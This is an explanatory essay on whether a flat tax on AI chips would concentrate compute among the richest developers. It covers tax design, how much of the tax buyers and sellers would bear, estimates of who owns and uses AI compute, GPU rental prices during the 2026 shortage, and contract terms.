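# Whether a flat tax on AI chips concentrates compute among the richest developers

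## The tax and the argument against it

A flat chip tax charges every buyer the same rate on AI accelerators, which are processors built to train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. A developer's compute is the computing capacity it owns or rents, which for AI means mostly accelerators and the hours they run. People who want to tax compute hope to raise money, protect jobs or slow AI down. One objection to a flat rate is that universities, startups and open-source groups might have to give up a larger share of their compute than the richest companies would. That would make the field more concentrated and leave fewer outsiders able to study whether the most capable models are safe.

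### How a chip tax would work

Nvidia designs most of the AI chips sold on the open market. Google and Amazon design their own, and contract manufacturers, chiefly TSMC of Taiwan, make nearly all of these chips. About 90 percent of advanced chips come from factories outside the United States, according to Reason's *Trump's 25 Percent Tariff on Chip Imports Is Really an Export Tax* (2026). The largest buyers are the hyperscalers, very large data-center owners such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, most of which also rent compute to others. Some frontier labs, the developers of the most capable models, belong to hyperscalers, as Google DeepMind does. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute. Small users mostly rent by the hour or share a university cluster.

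A data center's owner and its user are often different companies. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) lists some of the arrangements. A company may run its own AI service in its own data center, or lease part of that center to a direct competitor. It may also contract for every server in someone else's building before construction begins.

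Under a levy at manufacture or import, the government would bill the manufacturer when a chip left the factory, or the importer when it crossed the border. The United States would mostly bill importers. There would be few taxpayers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 research agenda, supports governing AI through its chips because chips in large numbers are detectable, they are easy to count, and their supply chain is concentrated. These reasons apply equally well to taxing them. However, Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, warns in CSIS's *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States’ $3 Trillion AI Buildout* that a tariff on bare semiconductors would push buyers toward importing finished electronics with the chips already inside. A workable law would have to count the accelerators inside those products too.

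The company that sends a tax to the government does not necessarily bear the burden of it. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) distinguish the taxpayer, who owes the tax by law, from the remitter, who transfers it to the government, and both from the incidence, which is the economic burden after prices and contracts have adjusted. An importer would normally be both the taxpayer and the remitter of a chip tax. A graduate student who rents eight GPUs for a weekend would not owe the tax, and would bear it only to the extent that the importer, the server maker and the cloud company had each raised their prices.

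Legislators could set the rate in two ways. An ad valorem tax is a percentage of the price, while a specific tax is a fixed sum per chip or per unit of performance. Suppose a new accelerator costs $30,000 and an older one, a quarter as fast, costs $10,000. An ad valorem tax of 20 percent adds $6,000 to the price of the new chip and $2,000 to the price of the old one. A specific tax of $6,000 per chip also adds 20 percent to the price of the new chip, but it adds 60 percent to the price of the old one, which hurts buyers who rely on cheaper hardware. If the tax is instead based on performance and set at $6,000 for the new chip, it comes to $1,500 for the old one, or 15 percent of its price. All three taxes are flat in the sense that every buyer of a given chip faces the same rate.

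A tax on the import value of chips would probably take less from a company that designs its own than from a startup that buys the same computing power from Nvidia, because the company pays a manufacturer to make its chips and avoids Nvidia's profit margin. A charge per unit of performance would treat the two alike. Faivre and Cen reach a similar conclusion about data centers, arguing that a tax that covers a firm's internal use makes sense only per unit because there is no sale price to tax.

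Several other taxes are also called an "AI tax" or "compute tax", but they work differently. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, an article for the Brookings Institution, mainly distinguish between taxing AI services when people consume them and taxing the capital that produces them. A chip tax is a tax on capital. A token tax, which charges for the small units of text that a model processes, is a tax on consumption if it applies only to final users. Faivre and Cen point out that a token tax largely misses the training of new models, since a lab in the middle of a training run is not yet selling anything. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of token taxes, gives the example of a more efficient model that produces the same thousand tokens with half the arithmetic, which halves a tax on arithmetic but leaves the token tax unchanged. A chip tax differs from both because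 the buyer pays once, however much the chip is used, and chips already installed are not taxed.

Electricity taxes recur for as long as a machine runs, and they apply to old chips as well as new ones. Developers that lose money pay no profit tax. Ramzanali (2026) notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are currently unprofitable and pay no federal corporate income tax. A chip tax would apply to these large developers, but also to unprofitable startups.

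### The debate in 2026

Kevin O'Neil suggested energy, chips or compute time as tax bases in late 2025 (O'Neil, 2025, *Taxing AI to serve public good*), but the idea became prominent only the following spring. Anton Korinek told the Wall Street Journal in May 2026 that six months earlier one heard of it "only in very select circles" (PYMNTS, 2026, *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground*). Andrew Yang, the former presidential candidate, wants the government to tax AI instead of labor, because a tax discourages whatever it falls on and he expects jobs to be scarce (Angelo, 2026, *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it's time to 'stop taxing labor'*). He would pay the revenue directly to the public. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT, called a compute tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation", a view that Albrecht (2026) quotes and disputes in *A compute tax is a REALLY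 dumb idea*.

Proposals in Congress have focused on money and jobs. In August, Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released a draft by the committee's Democratic staff that would put a low single-digit tax on the gross receipts of data center operators and give the proceeds to affected workers and communities. The staff say the plan will not end data center development, and it exempts small local operators that do not sell to a hyperscaler. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* also describes two proposals from House members. Representative Andrea Salinas's bill would tax data centers above one megawatt at one cent per kilowatt-hour, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year. Representative Greg Casar proposes a tax on tokens, with a rate that would follow the unemployment rate. In an op-ed, Casar argued for charging more for AI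 that big corporations use than for AI that individuals use. Senator Bernie Sanders would require large AI companies to make a one-time transfer of stock to start a public wealth fund.

Policy researchers have mostly catalogued the options for taxing AI or warned against them. Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator counted 34 options in October, of which two concern chips: a tax on computer equipment, and a tariff or export fee on AI chips. Ramzanali's reasons for taxing AI include the long use of taxes to check concentrations of economic and political power, whereas the concentration objection predicts that a flat chip tax would have the opposite effect. Korinek and Lockwood advise against taxing AI hardware for now and compare it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, which also appeared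 at Brookings, see a conflict between the stated aims, because a tax that sharply reduces AI use erodes its own base, while one that raises substantial revenue probably does little to slow AI. That trade-off applies to any plan to both slow the labs and compensate small users from the proceeds.

Nobody in office appears to have proposed a flat excise on accelerators to slow frontier AI. Neither Leddy's round-up nor Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) mentions such a measure. The closest proposal may be in a report by Sanders that, according to the Tax Foundation, recommends excise taxes on automating technology, but his concern there is workers. The federal government already charges for some AI chips, through the 25 percent import tariff of January 2026 and a levy on Nvidia's and AMD's sales to China, but neither was intended to slow AI. Some members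 of Congress do want a slowdown, and Roll Call mentions bills that would halt data center construction until regulation is in place. In the tax debate, slowing AI is raised as an objection to a tax at least as often as it is raised as a goal. Senator Mike Rounds told Roll Call that a tax would send development elsewhere.

Even the supporters who speak of slowing AI may not mean frontier training. Johnson was talking about how quickly firms automate work. So are Jonathan Choi and Paul Connell, whose paper has "AI deceleration" in its title. The abstract in TaxProf Blog's *Choi & Connell* (2026) describes a sales tax on AI use that rises when real wages fall and becomes a subsidy when they grow. Such a tax could slow the spread of chatbots in offices while having little effect on frontier training.

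### The concentration objection

Spelled out, the objection to a flat chip tax has five premises:

1. The tax raises the price that small users pay for compute.
2. Small users cut back by a larger percentage than frontier labs do.
3. Compute therefore becomes more concentrated.
4. Independent safety research shrinks. (This is research on the risks and control of AI by people whom the developers of the models do not employ.)
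5. The result is less safe than having no tax.

Compute becomes more concentrated if small users cut back by a larger fraction than the labs. Suppose small users start with a share s of all compute and cut back by a fraction a, while the labs hold the rest and cut back by a fraction b. The small users' new share is s(1 − a) / (s(1 − a) + (1 − s)(1 − b)), which is smaller than s exactly when a is larger than b. If they start with 5 percent (an invented figure) and cut back by 40 percent while the labs cut back by 10 percent, they end up with about 3.4 percent. Showing that a is in fact larger than b requires evidence about how each group responds to prices.

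The claim about safety research does not depend on the claim about concentration. A research group's own compute limits what it can do, whatever its share of the world total. A tax that made everyone cut their compute by a quarter would leave concentration unchanged, but the group might still have to run a quarter fewer experiments. Compute could also become more concentrated while research that needs little of it carried on as before. The two claims therefore support the conclusion about safety separately, and refuting one would not refute the other.

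Luck has made the fullest case for the first three premises. In 2025, just after President Trump proposed a 100 percent tariff on semiconductors, he estimated that it could raise the cost of an AI server by as much as 75 percent. (Chips are only part of a server's cost; in proportion, a 20 percent tax would add up to 15 percent.) He argued that Google, Amazon and Microsoft have the cash to absorb such an increase in the short term, whereas labs and startups with annual budgets under $10 million do not. CSIS calls the outcome a "dangerous concentration dynamic". The mechanism is plausible, but Luck compares only the two groups' ability to pay and doesn't estimate how far either would reduce its purchases. His example is also odd, because a lab with $10 million couldn't compete at the frontier even without a tariff. At $30,000 each, that budget buys about 330 accelerators, with nothing left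 for electricity or salaries. Such a lab could lose some of the smaller-scale work it can do now.

Meghan Ostertag of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, comes closest to the second premise. Her June 2026 paper for ITIF, *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, argues that higher costs would discourage adoption, "particularly for smaller firms with fewer resources". Her examples are pharmaceutical development, weather forecasting and fraud detection, and the firms she has in mind mostly use AI without developing it. A small insurer that gives up a fraud detector because the price rose is worse off, but this does not change which developers hold compute. Faivre and Cen raise a related worry about small deployers, the firms that build products on other companies' models. They think lobbying by well-resourced AI firms could weaken a tax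 until it protected incumbents and shifted costs downward. They also see an advantage in taxes, because small firms already know how to file them, while most AI regulation is less familiar.

Neither Luck nor Ostertag mentions safety research. Luck defends American innovation and service exports, and Ostertag defends productivity growth. The last two premises come from people who might welcome slower progress at the frontier if it did not also reduce the number of independent researchers checking on it. Both think-tank authors also oppose levies of this kind in general. Luck wants tariffs that spare technology investment, and ITIF rejects compute taxes whoever pays them. Their point about small firms could still be right, but exempting universities and startups would leave most of their case against the tax intact. That exemption might be enough for someone who objects only to the flat rate.

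## What concentration means and how compute is distributed now

The objection predicts that a flat tax would make compute more concentrated, but people use "concentrated" to mean at least four things. It can mean that a few companies own most of the chips, that a few developers use most of them, or that hardly anyone can afford a frontier training run (training a model as capable as the best in existence). It can also mean that there is a wide gap between the leaders and everyone else, in compute or in what their models can do. A tax could change one of these without changing the others.

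### Two indices and an invented market

Economists usually measure the concentration of ownership or use with an index of shares. The top-five share is the sum of the five largest holders' shares. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) squares every holder's percentage share and adds the squares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal holders score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal holders that would produce the same score. Squaring gives large holders disproportionate weight. One holder with 30 percent contributes 900 points, while thirty holders with 1 percent each contribute 30 in total.

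In a hypothetical market with 100 units of compute, five labs use 80 units and twenty small users have one unit each. A frontier training run takes 10 units. The table shows two possible outcomes of a tax, with the total held at 100 to keep the arithmetic simple. In the first, the two weakest labs lose 5 units to the leading lab. In the second, every small user loses a fifth of its compute, the leading lab loses 2 units, and the two weakest labs grow.

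| | Units used by the five labs | Units per small user | Top-five share | HHI | Labs able to do a frontier run | Leader's compute relative to a small user's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tax | 30, 20, 15, 10, 5 | 1 | 80% | 1,670 | 4 | 30 times |
| Leader gains from weak labs | 35, 20, 15, 7, 3 | 1 | 80% | 1,928 | 3 | 35 times |
| Weak labs gain from small users | 28, 20, 15, 12, 9 | 0.8 | 84% | 1,647 | 4 | 35 times |

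The HHI rises by 258 points when the leader gains from the weak labs, even though no small user loses compute. The objection describes a different outcome, in which the small users lose out, but there the HHI falls slightly and only the top-five share rises. Ownership may not change at all. If three cloud companies own the 100 units in shares of 40, 35 and 25, the HHI for owners is 3,450 in every row.

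Neither index would change if all 25 users gave up a quarter of their compute, but the fourth lab would drop from 10 units to 7.5 and could no longer do a frontier run.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that the five largest hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. An earlier version of the estimate had the share rising from about 60 percent to about two-thirds, so revisions can shift the level by several points, but both versions show an increase. Google alone owns about a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together own just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or compute they rent abroad.

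There is no public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates who owns them from the chip designers' sales. It converts each model into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, though real performance varies with the task. It then divides the total among the buyers, assigning Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips to the companies that designed them. Nvidia's customers are harder to separate because Nvidia discloses only that the largest cloud companies bring in about half of its data-center revenue. Epoch AI splits that half using analysts' estimates and checks the result against each company's capital spending. For example, analysts had put Meta at about 11 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue. That would mean the share of Meta's capital spending going to Nvidia fell in 2025, during an AI building boom, so Epoch AI made a sensible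 judgment call and raised the estimate to about 13 percent.

These figures give a rough HHI for owners. Google's 25 percent contributes 625 points and Meta's roughly 10 percent contributes 100. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together own another 36 percent, with none larger than Google, and no other company seems to own more than about 5 percent. Depending on how those holdings are split, the HHI is between about 1,150 and 1,600, equivalent to a market of six to nine equal owners.

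### Who uses them

Ownership figures leave out labs that rent their compute. When OpenAI trains a model on Microsoft's servers, for example, Epoch AI counts the chips as Microsoft's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) gives a first estimate of use. It found that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The estimate is uncertain partly because the world total is uncertain. Chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then, but new chips take time to install. About 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

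In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) added estimates for the individual labs. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX.

| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Power capacity that the company disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | An estimated 46% of Google's running chips |
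| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Power capacity given in an OpenAI memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | An estimated half of Meta's running chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Known data centers |

The central estimates add up to about 6.1 million, or 38 percent of 16 million running H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) shows that some of these estimates are better supported than others. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, and a separate calculation from its reported cloud spending gives a similar estimate of 1.64 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic's estimate is based on a memo that a competitor wrote for its investors. The memo put Anthropic's capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was about 42 percent of OpenAI's. Google has said that half of its AI compute goes to its cloud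 business, but how much of each half serves DeepMind is largely guesswork. Meta also needs chips to recommend posts and advertisements, and Epoch AI calls its own estimate of that split "pretty rough".

The five labs contribute only about 325 points to an HHI calculated by user. The full index can't be calculated without knowing who uses the other 62 percent of compute, but compute is probably less concentrated by use than by ownership, at least if DeepMind and Google's advertising business count as separate users.

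In the spring of 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The deal affected the measures of concentration differently. The chips kept the same owner, and the five labs' combined share of use didn't change, since both companies are among the five. But SpaceXAI handed over roughly half of the compute it had been using at the end of 2025, and on the figures for that date, the transfer would raise the HHI for users by about 20 points.

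A chip tax could also affect ownership and use differently. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so the tax would fall on chips bought by Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, Google and smaller cloud companies. The labs' share of use would change only if those owners changed how much compute they rented out, to whom or at what price. If the owners bought fewer chips and cut every customer's compute by the same proportion, users' shares would stay the same. If they bought just as many but OpenAI outbid a startup to rent them, use would become more concentrated while ownership stayed the same. Ownership could even become less concentrated while use became more concentrated. Anthropic planned to buy many TPUs in 2026, and each chip a lab buys instead of renting lowers the hyperscalers' share of ownership.

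### What small users hold

Large users hold part of the 62 percent that the five labs do not use. By the same estimates, Meta's recommendation systems alone used about 800,000 H100-equivalents, more than SpaceXAI's entire fleet. Epoch AI doesn't attempt a full breakdown of the rest, but suggests it includes compute used by less prominent language model developers, by companies that run open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download), and for image, video and biology AI.

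Epoch AI's data contain no separate figures for universities, startups or open-source groups. Its ownership estimates have an "Other" category that combines small cloud companies, government-backed projects, ordinary businesses that buy their own chips, and scientific institutions such as the US national laboratories. Compute that a startup rents from Amazon counts toward Amazon's total instead. *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, from the newsletter Superintelligence, reports an Epoch AI study in which private companies controlled 80 percent of the computing power. That leaves at most a fifth for governments and universities combined, though the study covered supercomputers, not the small clusters that many university groups use.

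Even with a complete census, small users would barely affect either index. If a hundred universities had 1,000 H100s each (an invented figure), they would hold 0.6 percent of running compute. If a tax made them all give up half, the five labs' share would rise from 38.3 to 38.4 percent, a change far smaller than the uncertainty about OpenAI alone. Testing the objection therefore requires looking at small users' own compute.

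### Paying for the frontier, and the distance to it

The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An H100 working at a fifth of its peak 8-bit speed would need about 350 million hours to do that many. At $1.30 an hour, a long-term rental price from August 2025, the run would cost about $460 million. The lab in Philip Luck's example, with $10 million a year, could pay for about 2 percent of it. Developers also need compute for more than the final run. OpenAI, for example, used most of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and other research. Staying at the frontier costs far more than one run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data center at $38 billion, and Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

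The entry price, the cost of a frontier training run, has been rising nearly fourfold a year, because the compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 while chips have become only roughly 30 percent more cost-effective a year. At that rate of increase, a 20 percent rise in the price of compute adds as much to the entry price as seven weeks of ordinary growth. Universities and small startups could not afford a frontier run even without a tax. In this sense of concentration, a tax therefore matters mainly to second-tier labs, which can only just afford a run or fall slightly short.

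The leaders are much closer in model capability than these sums suggest. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months on the company's index of general capabilities in the first months of 2026. In cyber capabilities the lag was six to seven months in October, and the top open-weight model came from the Chinese company Z.ai, even though Chinese companies own little of the world's compute. A university that downloads such a model gets close to the frontier without paying for the training.

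These comparisons cover only released models. In the August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models. The true gap is therefore probably larger than the measured one.

### The trend without a tax

Compute is already becoming more concentrated. The hyperscalers' share of ownership rose by eight percentage points in less than two years, although Nvidia reported that other customers led its growth in the quarter that ended in January 2026. Among users, OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's stock tripled, and by the end of that year OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the compute in operation. Epoch AI calculates that if the two labs together start with 20 percent and their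 compute grows 33 percent faster than the world's, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five.

More recent figures show the same trend, though less sharply. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. But hourly rental prices rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, so some of the extra spending went to higher prices rather than more compute.

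Patel expects the two labs to increase their share of compute faster than that. He estimates that they are taking about a third of the compute added in 2026 and will take 40 to 50 percent in 2027, which would give them most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028. He thinks they can outbid everyone else because a megawatt of compute costs $10 million to $15 million a year, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. But he says they could still be stopped, because getting 70 percent of the world's compute might require paying $25 million to $50 million per megawatt, and Google, Meta and Amazon might not be willing to sell so much. Labs that hold back their best models also earn less and can bid less. This is one analyst's forecast, and it depends on present growth continuing for two more years.

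The effect of a tax on concentration is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened by the same date without it, so the untaxed trend matters. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two labs' share rises from 20 percent to nearly 27 percent in the first year with no tax. If a tax began that year and their share reached 28 percent, a before-and-after comparison would attribute 8 points to the tax, which had caused little more than 1. If their share reached 25 percent, the tax would have reduced concentration relative to the untaxed trend, even though the share had risen. Annual estimates would be too imprecise to show which of these had happened, since the interval for DeepMind alone runs from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

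Everyone else's share falls from 80 to about 73 percent in that first year. But the world's compute triples that year, so the others end up with 2.75 times as much as they had. A small user could lose share every year while its compute grows, and a tax could slow that growth considerably without its compute ever falling.

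## Whether the tax reaches the price that small users pay

A chip tax reaches small users only through the prices they pay for rented GPUs, servers or access to models, and the companies in between may absorb some of it. These companies would probably absorb nearly all of it in a shortage like that of early 2026, but they would pass most of it on once chips are plentiful.

### How buyers and sellers split a tax

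A tax's pass-through is the share of it that shows up in the buyer's price. In a competitive market, pass-through depends on the elasticities of supply and demand. The supply elasticity is the percentage by which sellers raise output when the price they receive after tax rises by one percent, and the demand elasticity is the percentage by which buyers cut purchases when the price they pay rises by one percent.

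Suppose buyers pay p for a chip and the government takes t, so that sellers keep p − t. The market clears when D(p) = S(p − t), where D is the quantity demanded and S the quantity supplied. If the tax rises by a small amount dt, the buyer's price rises by some amount dp, and the two quantities stay equal only if D′dp = S′(dp − dt), where D′ and S′ are the slopes of the two curves. Rearranging gives dp/dt = S′ / (S′ − D′). For a small tax, multiplying top and bottom by price over quantity turns the slopes into elasticities:

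pass-through = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + absolute demand elasticity)

Buyers and sellers share the tax, and whichever side finds it harder to change its behavior bears more of it. If the elasticity of supply is 1 and the elasticity of demand is −1, each side bears half.

If factories can't make more chips and wouldn't make fewer, the supply elasticity is zero and so is the pass-through. Buyers wanted exactly the available number of chips at the old price, so at any higher price some would go unsold. Sellers cut their pre-tax price until buyers pay what they paid before. Every buyer gets as many chips as it would have without the tax, and the tax comes entirely out of the sellers' profits, provided it isn't so large that they would rather stop producing.

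At the other extreme, sellers can expand output indefinitely at a constant cost, and competition has pushed the price down to that cost. Sellers can't accept less, so the price rises by the full tax and buyers cut back.

Nvidia has enough market power to choose its price, so neither description fits it. For a dominant seller with a constant production cost c per chip, a fixed tax per chip works like an increase in c. If demand is a straight line that reaches zero at price a, the most profitable price is (a + c)/2, so a $6,000 tax raises the price by $3,000. If demand instead has a constant elasticity of −e, with e above 1, the most profitable price is c × e/(e − 1). This is a fixed multiple of cost, greater than 1, so the price rises by more than the tax.

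A percentage tax has a milder effect on the seller's choice of price than a fixed sum, because the seller lowers its tax bill whenever it lowers its price. The difference is large for a company as profitable as Nvidia. *AI Value Capture*, a SemiAnalysis report (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), puts Nvidia's gross margin, the part of the price left after production costs, at about 75 percent. At that margin, a $30,000 chip costs about $7,500 to make. A 20 percent tax affects the seller's choice of price like a 20 percent rise in production cost, which here is only about $1,500.

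| Shape of demand | Buyer's price with a $6,000 tax per chip | Buyer's price with a 20 percent tax |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $33,000 | $30,750 |
| Constant elasticity | $54,000 | $36,000 |

In theory alone, then, the price of the same chip could rise by anywhere from $750 to $24,000. The top figure is hard to believe, since it requires buyers to be no more sensitive to price at $54,000 than at $30,000. All four figures also assume that the seller can choose how much to produce. If a dominant seller would like to sell more chips than its suppliers can make, the fixed-output case applies instead, and a moderate tax does not change the price buyers pay.

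Sellers absorb less of a tax in one country than of a worldwide tax, because they can ship chips elsewhere. If total output is fixed and buyers everywhere are equally sensitive to price, the share of the tax passed on to buyers equals the share of chips that go to untaxed countries. If a quarter of the chips went abroad (an invented share), American buyers would pay $1,500 of a $6,000 tax, even in a complete shortage.

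### The shortage of 2026

For most of 2026, the chip market looked much like the case of fixed output. In May, Nishball and colleagues expected demand for TSMC's 3-nanometer production lines to exceed capacity in the second half of the year, and factories for DRAM, the main type of computer memory, were already running above 90 percent of capacity. In July, Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) wrote in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* that chip production had become the bottleneck by early 2026.

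The rental market was just as tight. By March, cloud companies had no GPUs of any type left to rent on demand, meaning by the hour without a commitment, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. When the firm looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked were sold out. Some customers were competing to rent B200s, a newer Nvidia chip, from Amazon at $14 an hour each. The price history that accompanies SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives the following hourly rates for an H100. Each range covers the middle half of the prices in the firm's survey.

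| Period | On demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 (second quarter) | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Late 2024 (fourth quarter) | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
| February 2026 | Sold out | $1.80–2.35 |
| March 2026 | Sold out | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | Sold out | $2.10–2.70 |

One-year rental rates for H100s rose by almost 40 percent between October and March, although the owners had paid for many of the chips years earlier. Rents followed scarcity rather than the cost of the hardware. A tax on new chips would have changed rents only by changing the number of chips available to rent, and it would hardly have changed that number because TSMC and the memory makers were already producing as much as they could.

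Nvidia might still have charged more. Nishball and colleagues argue that both Nvidia and TSMC were selling for much less than customers would have paid. If so, Nvidia could have added the whole tax to its price without losing a sale. But cloud companies paying the higher price would have had the same number of GPUs to rent to the same customers, and they were already charging as much as those customers would pay. The tax would have come out of the cloud companies' profits, which were large. According to the July report, a cloud company's annual return on a cluster rented out for a year at a time was as much as 40.7 percent.

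The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology lobby, draws the opposite conclusion from the shortage. It argues in *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) that because compute inputs are scarce, tariffs would only raise costs and slow construction. It estimates that a 25 percent tariff on chips and servers amounts to a 15.6 percent tax on building data centers, but this is right only if sellers pass on the whole tariff. The scarcer chips are, the less likely sellers are to do so, at least if they can't avoid the tariff by shipping elsewhere.

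Recent memory prices provide better evidence against complete absorption. In early 2026, contract prices for some types of memory were heading toward four or five times their level a year earlier. SemiAnalysis reports that server makers, to protect their margins, raised prices by significantly more than their component costs had risen, and that some cloud operators delayed or abandoned new clusters as a result. That looks like a pass-through above 100 percent. It isn't a clean test, because memory was in short supply and a tax doesn't take components off the market. But it suggests that companies in the middle of the supply chain may raise prices by more than their costs rise, at least for a few months.

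### What changed at the end of the year

Contract prices for Nvidia's top chips, the B300 and GB300, then fell 10 percent in November, according to SemiAnalysis figures reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). This was the first monthly fall on record for most contracts, and SemiAnalysis attributes it to new supply, not weaker demand. Elon Musk replied that rents for large, tightly connected clusters were still rising sharply and that the falls were mainly in clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs with slower networks. Musk has an interest here, because SpaceX rents compute both to and from other companies. If he is right, though, prices were falling in the part of the market that small users depend on.

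SpaceX had just cut its rates for small clusters from $15–$15.50 per GPU-hour to $10–$12, about what large customers such as Anthropic and Google already paid (Parekh, 2026, in the newsletter post *AI*). Small renters had therefore been paying an extra $3 to $5.50 an hour because of scarcity, and that premium disappeared without any change in taxes. By the end of November, some sellers had servers they couldn't sell, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*.

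The pass-through depends on whether chipmakers would produce fewer chips if they kept less of the price, so falling rents alone don't raise it. A company with unsold stock has an obvious reason to cut production. Supply is also more flexible over several years than over a few months, because TSMC and the memory makers decide how many factories to build. A tax will reach the price users pay if chips stop being scarce, and Parekh cites a June forecast from JPMorgan that AI chip shipments will rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

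The objection's first premise would have been close to false for the rest of 2026 if the tax had begun in March of that year, but it is probably true for a tax that begins in 2027 or later. Even then, small users could pay less than they did in 2026, because the tax would only slow the fall in rents.

### From the chip to the hourly rate

A 20 percent tax on chips raises rental prices by much less than 20 percent, even if every company in the supply chain passes it on in full. The GPU marketplace Akash Network cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that a rack of 72 GB300s costs about $3.99 million, which works out to about $55,000 per GPU. A 20 percent tax on the entire rack, including parts that a tax on accelerators alone would not cover, comes to about $11,000 per GPU.

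The cloud company has to recover that sum, with interest, from the hours it rents out. When Meta guaranteed a contract, the cloud company CoreWeave could borrow at 5.9 percent, whereas Nishball and colleagues put the rate for a leading GPU cloud without such a guarantee at around 10 percent. If a cloud company borrows the full amount of the tax, repays it over five years, and never leaves the GPU idle, the tax adds 30 cents an hour at the lower rate and 33 cents at the higher one.

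SemiAnalysis models a GB300 at about $4.00 an hour on a six-year fixed contract and $6.75 on a one-year contract. The tax would add 7.5 percent to the price a large lab pays on the longer contract but only 5 percent to the price a startup pays on the shorter one, because the startup's rate is already higher. But if short-term GPUs stand empty a third of the time, the cloud company has to collect 50 cents for the tax on each hour it rents out, which raises the startup's price by 7.4 percent. Nothing in these figures suggests that small renters would face a much larger percentage increase than the labs. Both would also pay far less in tax than the small renters at SpaceX had been paying extra because GPUs were scarce.

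Nvidia could pass more of the tax on to small users than to large ones. It charges all its customers similar prices for GPUs, but SemiAnalysis found that some of its networking equipment costs neoclouds (smaller companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) as much as twice what hyperscalers pay. For two comparable clusters, a 94 percent difference in networking costs makes the neocloud's whole system about 10 percent more expensive. Nvidia might try to recover part of a tax in the same way, by raising prices for neoclouds, which many startups rent from. But it doesn't want to depend on a handful of hyperscalers that design competing chips. In 2026 it began guaranteeing neoclouds a minimum income so that they could borrow and rent to smaller customers, which suggests that it wants to keep their business.

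### Who is protected by a contract

The timing favors the large labs because their contracts are longer. They dominate the market for four- to five-year contracts, which often cover 24,000 to 48,000 GB300s each. Smaller labs and AI startups mostly sign for one to three years. Companies that run open models for customers won't commit for more than one year, and they sometimes have to pay all the rent in advance. A lab with a five-year fixed price would pay nothing extra until the contract ended, unless the contract let the chips' owner add new taxes. Customers on short contracts would pay the new market rate at their next renewal.

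Small users would pay more even for old, untaxed chips if the tax reduced the supply of new ones. Renters would compete harder for the existing chips, so owners could charge more. A student renting a three-year-old H100 could pay extra because of a tax on new chips, and the H100's owner would keep the extra money.

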